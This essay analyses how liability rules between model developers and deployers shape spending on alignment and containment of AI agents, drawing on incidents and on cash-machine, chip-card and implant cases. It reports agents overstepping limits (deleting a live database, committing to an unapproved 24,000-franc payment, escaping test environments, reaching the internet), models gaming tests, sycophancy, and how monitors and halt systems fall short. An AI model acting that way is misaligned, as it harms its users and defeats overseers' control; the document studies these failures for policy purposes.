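It seems natural to make both companies pay, since both can reduce the risk. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

Sharing losses is reasonable on grounds of fairness, but a fixed split does not give both companies enough reason to spend on prevention. Once deployers have contained their agents, alignment prevents $2 million of losses and costs $1 million, so the developer must bear at least half the losses for alignment to be worth paying for. Once the model is aligned, containment saves $30,000 per deployer and costs $20,000, so a deployer must bear at least two-thirds. These shares total more than the whole loss. Shavell reaches the same conclusion about two parties who independently contribute to an accident and pay fixed shares of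 the damage.

A negligence rule avoids this problem because each company's share depends on what it did. Suppose a court requires the developer to pay for all the losses if it failed to align its model, and for none if it succeeded. The developer would rather spend $1 million on alignment than pay $4 million in damages. The deployers then expect to bear any remaining losses, so each spends $20,000 on containment to reduce its expected loss from $50,000 to $20,000. With both precautions in place, the total cost is $5 million.

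Shavell shows that strict liability can achieve the same result if the developer has a defence against claims from careless customers. The developer would pay for every loss except those of deployers that had not contained their agents. Deployers would contain their agents to stay eligible for compensation, and the developer would align its model to have fewer losses to pay for.

A third possibility is to make the total payments larger than the loss. Deployers would bear their own losses and the developer would pay the state a fine of the same size, so each company would face the full cost of every failure. The state would have difficulty finding out about failures, because a deployer would gain nothing by reporting one.

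| Rule | What the developer does | What deployers do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers bear their own losses | Nothing | Contain | $6m |
| Developer refunds every loss | Aligns | Nothing | $6m |
| Each side bears half | Aligns only if deployers do not contain | Contain only if the developer does not align | $6m |
| Developer pays if it did not align | Aligns | Contain | $5m |
| Developer pays unless the deployer did not contain | Aligns | Contain | $5m |
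| Deployers bear their losses and the developer pays a matching fine | Aligns | Contain | $5m |

These totals assume that courts make no mistakes and cost nothing to use. Real courts often divide blame by percentage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that holds developers and deployers liable in proportion to their fault in some discrimination cases over automated decisions. Such a rule can work as well as ordinary negligence if courts judge both companies' care correctly. But juries may adjust the percentages to reach a result they like. The paper cites research by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states where such victims recover nothing than in states without that cut-off.

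### Why careless training is hard to prove

A court can judge a deployer's containment fairly easily. It can establish whether the company had a separate backup on the day of the deletion, and an expert can explain what a backup would have saved. The permissions on an access key are also recorded, so the court can check them.

Training is much harder to assess. The claimant must identify something a careful developer would have done differently and show that it would have prevented this particular action, but there is no simple way to replay the incident with a better-trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, especially because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risks.

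*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. A log of its actions would show when it went beyond the request and that nobody had approved the payment. The log would be good evidence of a missing approval step, but would reveal little about whether the developer had trained the model carelessly.

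Yao argues that courts should rely mainly on such logs, because research into the inner workings of AI models is not yet reliable enough to serve as evidence. Courts should also not treat a missing log as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled it. This approach would help courts see where an agent went wrong, but it would not remove the problem of foreseeability, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts will make negligence by developers difficult to prove.

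A negligence rule can fail to make developers invest in alignment if careless training is hard to prove. Suppose deployers could prove it in only one case out of five. A developer that skipped alignment would expect to pay 20% of $4 million, or $800,000, which is less than the $1 million that alignment costs. It would therefore skip alignment, the deployers would still contain their agents, and the total cost would return to $6 million. With these figures, the developer has a financial reason to invest in alignment only if claimants can prove carelessness in more than a quarter of cases.

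Shavell illustrates the general point with a driver who seldom checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't observe this habit, so it can't include it in the standard of care, and negligence law gives the driver too little reason to improve. Strict liability gives drivers a reason to take every useful precaution, including those a court can't observe. Uncertain standards can also cause too much care, since people may do more than the law requires to avoid a mistaken verdict. Under negligence law, an AI developer is likely to spend a lot on tests and documents that look good in court, whether or not they make the model safer.

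*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century partly because injured people struggled to prove what a manufacturer had done wrong. Making developers strictly liable, with a defence if the deployer was careless, would suit AI agents for the same reason. A court would have to check only the deployer's permissions, backups and approval steps, and the developer could decide which training was worth paying for. The EU's Product Liability Directive comes close to this for consumers but does not cover businesses' losses.

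Herbosch similarly recommends making developers of complex agents strictly liable, but reducing what they owe if the deployer was careless. Deployers that had received better information would have to take more care. A developer could therefore reduce its liability by telling deployers about a known weakness, which would encourage it to disclose what it finds in testing.

Legal costs are the best argument against this rule. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumed that the legal system cost nothing to run. His later survey cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives through the legal system costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. In the example, the developer would still owe $2 million a year after both sides had taken precautions. At a dollar of expenses per dollar of compensation, the total would rise by $2 million to $7 million, which is worse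 than leaving the losses with the deployers. The rule would be an improvement only if each dollar of compensation cost less than 50 cents to deliver. An automatic refund written into a contract might cost that little, but a lawsuit probably would not.

### Outsiders and firms that cannot pay

So far deployers have suffered the losses, which gives them a reason to contain their agents regardless of the law. If the losses fall on outsiders who have no legal claim, neither company has that reason, so both would do nothing and the total would be $10 million.

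Outsiders can't bargain in advance over who bears the loss. Herbosch gives the example of a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. The cyclist did not choose the technology, may not have known that the car used it, and could not have negotiated with the developer. Making cyclists bear the loss would not encourage them to avoid a risk they can't see. The case for making the developer and deployer pay is therefore much stronger when an agent harms outsiders than when it harms businesses that chose to use it.

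Negligence law also leaves outsiders to bear any losses that remain when both companies have taken reasonable care. A deployer might therefore use an agent that each year earns it $10,000 and causes outsiders an average of $20,000 in harm. Strict liability would make the deployer or developer pay for that harm, which would lead it to drop the agent or at least find a safer use for it.

Liability of either kind has little influence on a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up has $200,000 in assets, and its agent could cause an outsider a $1 million loss. Containment would cost $20,000 and reduce the chance of that loss from 10% to 4%. Because the start-up can lose no more than it owns, containment is worth at most $12,000 to it, so it takes the risk. With these figures, a company needs assets of about $333,000 before the threat of a lawsuit makes containment worthwhile.

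Shavell discusses several remedies, including holding a larger company liable if it has some control over the smaller one. A developer that was liable for harm caused by its customers' agents might refuse to supply a start-up that left an agent unsupervised, or insist on an approval step. Compulsory insurance can also help if the insurer can see what precautions a policyholder takes and sets the premium accordingly. Insurance should work better for containment than for alignment, because insurers already ask about access controls and backups but learn little about training.

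### Reputation and competition

Developers spend money on alignment even though their contracts leave most losses with customers. In the simple example, a developer that bears no losses spends nothing, so the example must leave out some of developers' reasons for spending.

Reputation is the most obvious incentive for developers to spend on alignment when they aren't liable. After the 100 deployers have contained their agents, about four will suffer a failure each year, and alignment would prevent two of those. If each failure cost the developer more than $500,000 in lost business, alignment would pay for itself without any liability. A disaster that everyone blamed on the model could easily cost that much. But the public often blames someone else, as it did after the PocketOS deletion. Reputation also gives developers little reason to prevent failures that customers keep quiet.

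A safer model can also be easier to sell, especially to cautious customers such as banks. Tsoy finds that competition among the businesses using a model generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals. Competition among developers may help less, since Tsoy finds in a brief extension that it lowers their fees but does not change how much they invest in safety. The analysis covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, so it gives little guidance about the worst risks.

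Some of the benefits of alignment research go to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses these spillovers and the high upfront cost of safety research as possible distortions in the frontier AI industry. If a developer publishes a better way to train models to stay within their instructions, its rivals can copy it, and their customers benefit without paying the developer. The developer could instead keep the method secret and advertise its safer model, but fewer people would be protected.

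### When alignment and containment overlap

The case for a rule that makes both companies act depends on alignment and containment preventing different accidents. In the example, some of the accidents they prevent are the same. With or without alignment, containment prevents 60% of the losses that would otherwise occur.

If alignment and containment overlapped completely, containment would also have stopped every accident that alignment prevented. Using both would then cost $7 million, more than either alone, and the law would do better to pick only one party. If they overlapped as little as possible, using both would prevent every loss, and the total cost would be only the $3 million spent on precautions. In the example, using both is worthwhile only if it brings the chance of loss below 3%.

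Backups and alignment probably reduce much of the same harm from accidental deletions, because a backup limits the loss whatever caused the deletion. A backup can't undo a leak of customer records or a payment to a thief, so alignment adds more protection in those cases.

Overlap also affects how each company responds to the other. In Tsoy's model, safety work by the developer and by its customers adds to the same total. When the developer does more, the customers do less, and overall safety doesn't improve until the developer alone exceeds what the customers would have chosen. A deployer with a much safer model may be right to drop an approval step that wastes its staff's time, but doing so is more worrying if the deployer overestimates the improvement or if someone else will bear the loss.

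With very capable agents, such as those that escaped from OpenAI's test environment, alignment and containment might instead depend on each other. Suppose a poorly aligned agent gets round its restrictions so often that containment reduces the chance of loss by only 15%. Containment would then cost each deployer $20,000 but save only $15,000, so deployers would not pay for it. If the developer had no reason to act either, the total would be $10 million. Alignment would make the restrictions effective again, giving deployers a reason to pay for them.

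## Whether liability has changed safety work in practice

Companies have added many safeguards after agent failures, most of them forms of containment. The best-known ones came before any publicly known legal claim, so reputation, political pressure and self-protection could explain them just as well as liability. Other industries provide better evidence, because researchers could observe what happened when a different party had to pay.

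### What companies changed

In July 2025, Replit's agent could reach a customer's live database while the customer was still building the software. SaaStr, which lost its data that way, considered this access the biggest problem. Within days, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, and better rollback, according to Fortune. He also promised a planning-only mode for discussing a project with the agent without risking the code. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database by default, so an agent that ignored a code freeze today would probably damage test data rather than live records.

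Railway acted just as quickly after PocketOS lost its database. By 1 May 2026, a week after the deletion, it was giving customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its API and was also delaying the deletion of backups (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's level of access. The delay probably took little work to add, because Railway already had software that scheduled deletions for later.

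OpenAI made the most extensive changes, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more research runs and estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

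In the August announcement, OpenAI also said it had begun applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. It is improving the rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour, training models to be more honest about what they have done, and adding more training on situations where a model could harm outside systems. OpenAI did not say how much this work costs.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how another agent got online a month later, on 20 September. The agent, which was in training, used a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

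OpenAI has since moved frontier training offline. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, explains that the company tests the new barriers by having its strongest models try to break through them. OpenAI has also built a central halt system that, according to its *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September the job ran for more than two hours after a person had begun checking it, so the new system would have helped only if staff had also decided to intervene sooner.

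A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Safety cases are harder to classify because they can draw on both a model's behaviour and the barriers around it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

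| Change | Date | Type | Known legal action by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit separates test and live databases | July 2025 | Containment | None |
| Railway delays deletions through its API | By 1 May 2026 | Containment | None |
| OpenAI isolates research runs and extends monitoring | July and August 2026 | Containment | None by a state |
| OpenAI applies alignment techniques to more of training | August 2026 | Alignment | None by a state |
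| OpenAI proposes safety cases | 28 September 2026 | Both | California announced its investigation that month |
| OpenAI describes offline training | 23 October 2026 | Containment | California had served a subpoena |
| OpenAI announces its halt system | 9 November 2026 | Containment | California sued a week later |

### Other explanations for the changes

California announced its investigation in September and served its subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua. The August measures therefore came before the investigation, and the halt system came before the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes all of its layers of protection, appeared two days after the lawsuit, but the company had already announced most of the measures in it.

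The timing does not rule out liability as a motive, because a company may fix a problem to avoid a lawsuit it expects. American law makes this easier, since courts generally don't let a victim use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness. OpenAI's lawyers would have seen the risk of a claim as soon as they learned of the break-in.

But the companies had other reasons to act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* links Replit's change to a public backlash and reports that Replit considered the feature essential for building trust. Replit also hosted the database that its agent had deleted, so customers who read about the incident had reason to worry about their own data.

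OpenAI faced political pressure as well. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported both the August slowdown and Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches by late September. OpenAI's agents had also compromised its own research systems before they reached Hugging Face, so it would have needed better barriers even if it never had to pay outsiders.

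For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in August that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

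These changes closely resemble OpenAI's, although AISI has no products or customers. Much of what OpenAI did may therefore be what any competent organisation does after such a scare. Liability may still have made OpenAI move faster or spend more.

### Little sign of alignment work for deployers

There is very little public evidence that a deployer's complaint or contract has led a model developer to change how it trains models to act as agents. OpenAI's August work is the clearest case of alignment work after an agent failure, but it came after OpenAI's own agents broke into a company that had no part in the test.

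Customers also tend to ask for containment. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would change the infrastructure that had made the loss worse. Another customer had already added a separate backup, and the thread also included requests for narrower keys. Railway could provide these protections but could not change Claude's training. A cloud host's forum naturally attracts such requests, so it is a poor sample of what deployers want from model developers.

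Complaints can affect training when enough people share them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users found it excessively flattering, and promised to refine its training to prevent this. The following month, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Programmers had complained that the earlier model sometimes wrote code that passed a test without solving the problem. Their complaints probably contributed, but Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to fix a flaw that made its product worse at programming.

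Both problems were common enough for ordinary users to notice. A model that deletes a live database once in a million tasks will affect far fewer people, and each may blame something other than the model. Reputation therefore seems likely to do more to improve everyday reliability than to prevent rare disasters.

Some of the missing evidence may be private. A bank could threaten to switch suppliers unless a developer trained its model to ask before making payments, and neither company would have any reason to announce it. Developers also rarely explain why they added a particular kind of training.

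The pattern fits the theory that deployers who bear their own losses will mostly pay for containment. But containment is also quicker to add and easier to announce. Railway changed its API within a week, while retraining a model can take months and may not fix the problem, so companies would probably add containment first even if the law made developers pay for all losses. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, observes that AI labs "moved quickly to lock things down" after the summer's incidents, and argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

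According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), current monitoring cannot fully make up for a model that misbehaves, because developers cannot yet guarantee their agents will behave as intended and several properties that help monitors catch misbehavior are weakening.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to "secure the systems they control". This is a sensible rule for containment. It would also suit OpenAI by spreading the duty across thousands of other companies, and a deployer that followed it perfectly would still depend on model training it could not inspect.

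### Cash machines in Britain and America

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how American and British banks handled cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer had authorised it. British banks often insisted that their systems could not be wrong and that customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" must be mistaken, careless or lying.

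The British approach could be very hard on customers and even bystanders. Prosecutors charged a police sergeant with theft after somebody withdrew money with a card he had confiscated from a suspect. He was cleared only because his colleagues found the woman who had used the cash machine next.

Anderson found that most frauds exploited ordinary mistakes in how banks ran their systems, such as poor control over staff and the posting of cards, and did not require breaking any codes. A bank that refuses to believe its customers has little reason to look for such mistakes. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively.

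The American rule invited some false claims. Anderson cited an estimate that these cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, a modest price for a rule that gave banks a reason to find their own faults.

Anderson's comparison supports the idea that liability affects how well a company spends its security budget as well as how much it spends. But it is not a controlled study. He drew heavily on individual cases and on what he learned about banks' practices, and the countries' banks had different equipment and faced different criminals as well as different liability rules.

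The comparison with AI is closest when a consumer buys an agent directly from a model developer. Like the British bank, the developer runs the system and understands it far better than the customer. A business deployer has much more control than a bank customer, who could do little beyond guarding a card and a PIN. Full refunds from the developer could therefore make deployers careless, just as the British rule made banks careless.

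Banks also had many disputed withdrawals to learn from. A developer might see only a few serious deletions a year, in different software and under different permissions, so it would be harder to tell which change in training would have prevented them.

### The chip-card deadline

In the United States, the bank that issued a card used to bear most losses when a thief used a copy of it in a shop. From 1 October 2015, the card networks moved that loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. The shop's side paid if the customer's card had a chip but the shop could read only the stripe, and the bank paid if it had issued a card without a chip.

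Visa counted about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards when the rule took effect and more than three million roughly three years later. It also reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. These figures probably overstate the effect of the rule alone, because Visa had promoted the change and shops that upgraded early may have been more careful in other ways.

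The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) covers both shops and remote purchases, such as those made online:

| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | –21% |
| Remote | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | +34% |
| Total | $7.08bn | $7.48bn | +6% |

A chip does not protect purchases made by typing in the card number, so some thieves probably moved online. Online shopping was growing anyway, which explains part of the increase. The rule clearly moved investment towards chips, but total fraud did not fall in the first full year.

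Some shops also had to pay for fraud during delays they could not control. In a 2016 lawsuit, two Florida retailers complained that they had bought chip readers but still had to cover losses from counterfeit cards while they waited for the card industry to certify the equipment.

A similar rule could work for some kinds of containment. Suppose a customer gives its agent a key that can delete everything on a cloud host. The customer would bear the loss if the host had offered a narrower key, such as one that can only manage web domains, and the host would bear it otherwise. Either side could determine who was liable in minutes from the host's records, and both would know in advance how to avoid paying.

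Alignment has no equivalent of the chip in payment cards, because no certificate or device shows that a model will stop before it uses a password it found by chance. A developer forced to meet a fixed standard might train its model to pass the test without making it safer elsewhere. The card networks also had contracts that covered both banks and shops, whereas no single organisation has similar reach over model developers, agent vendors, cloud hosts and deployers.

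Attackers could also switch to weaker targets. If companies protected databases but left email accounts open, a criminal who hijacked an agent would use the email account. Accidental failures aren't aimed at the weakest protection, so the displacement of card fraud is a better guide to crime than to ordinary mistakes.

### Medical implants

In the 1980s a small American company, Vitek, made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but defending them cost it much more than it had earned from selling Teflon for the implants. Around the same time, silicone makers faced large numbers of claims over breast implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of their materials for permanent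 implants.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits. This difference-in-differences design helps separate the effect of the lawsuits from trends that affected all medical devices. For example, if implant patents fell from 100 to 80 a year while the others rose from 100 to 120, implant patents would be a third below the 120 the trend suggested.

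Galasso and Luo found a relative fall of roughly a third in implant patents, but no significant fall in the suppliers' own patents on polymers, the family of materials that includes Teflon. The suppliers had other customers, so they could leave the implant business and continue their research, while the companies that needed their materials suffered most.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act lets a supplier of raw materials or components leave a lawsuit early unless it also made or sold the implant, or failed to deliver what the implant maker had ordered. It does not protect suppliers of silicone for breast implants.

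The study is good evidence that heavy liability for an upstream supplier can reduce what companies further down the chain can make, but it does not show that the lawsuits made patients worse off overall. It counts patents, which cover inventions whether or not they are safe, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been as harmful as Vitek's. Suppliers also won most of the lawsuits, so the cost of defending weak claims may have mattered more than the damages for strong ones.

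Model developers could not leave as easily as DuPont did, because selling access to models is a main business for OpenAI and Anthropic, while implants were a tiny market for DuPont. They would be more likely to raise prices or turn away risky customers, such as small hospitals that could not prove they had good safeguards. Like DuPont, a volunteer who publishes a free model has much less to lose by stopping.

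DuPont also did not design the jaw implant, and the same Teflon worked well in other products. A model developer, by contrast, shapes how an agent chooses its actions, and may know from its own tests that the model has a dangerous tendency. Protection like that in the 1998 Act would be easy to justify for a company that merely hosts an agent's files. It would fit a model developer poorly, because a supplier's liability under the Act depends on whether it delivered what the implant maker ordered, and a deployer cannot write an exact specification for how a model should behave.
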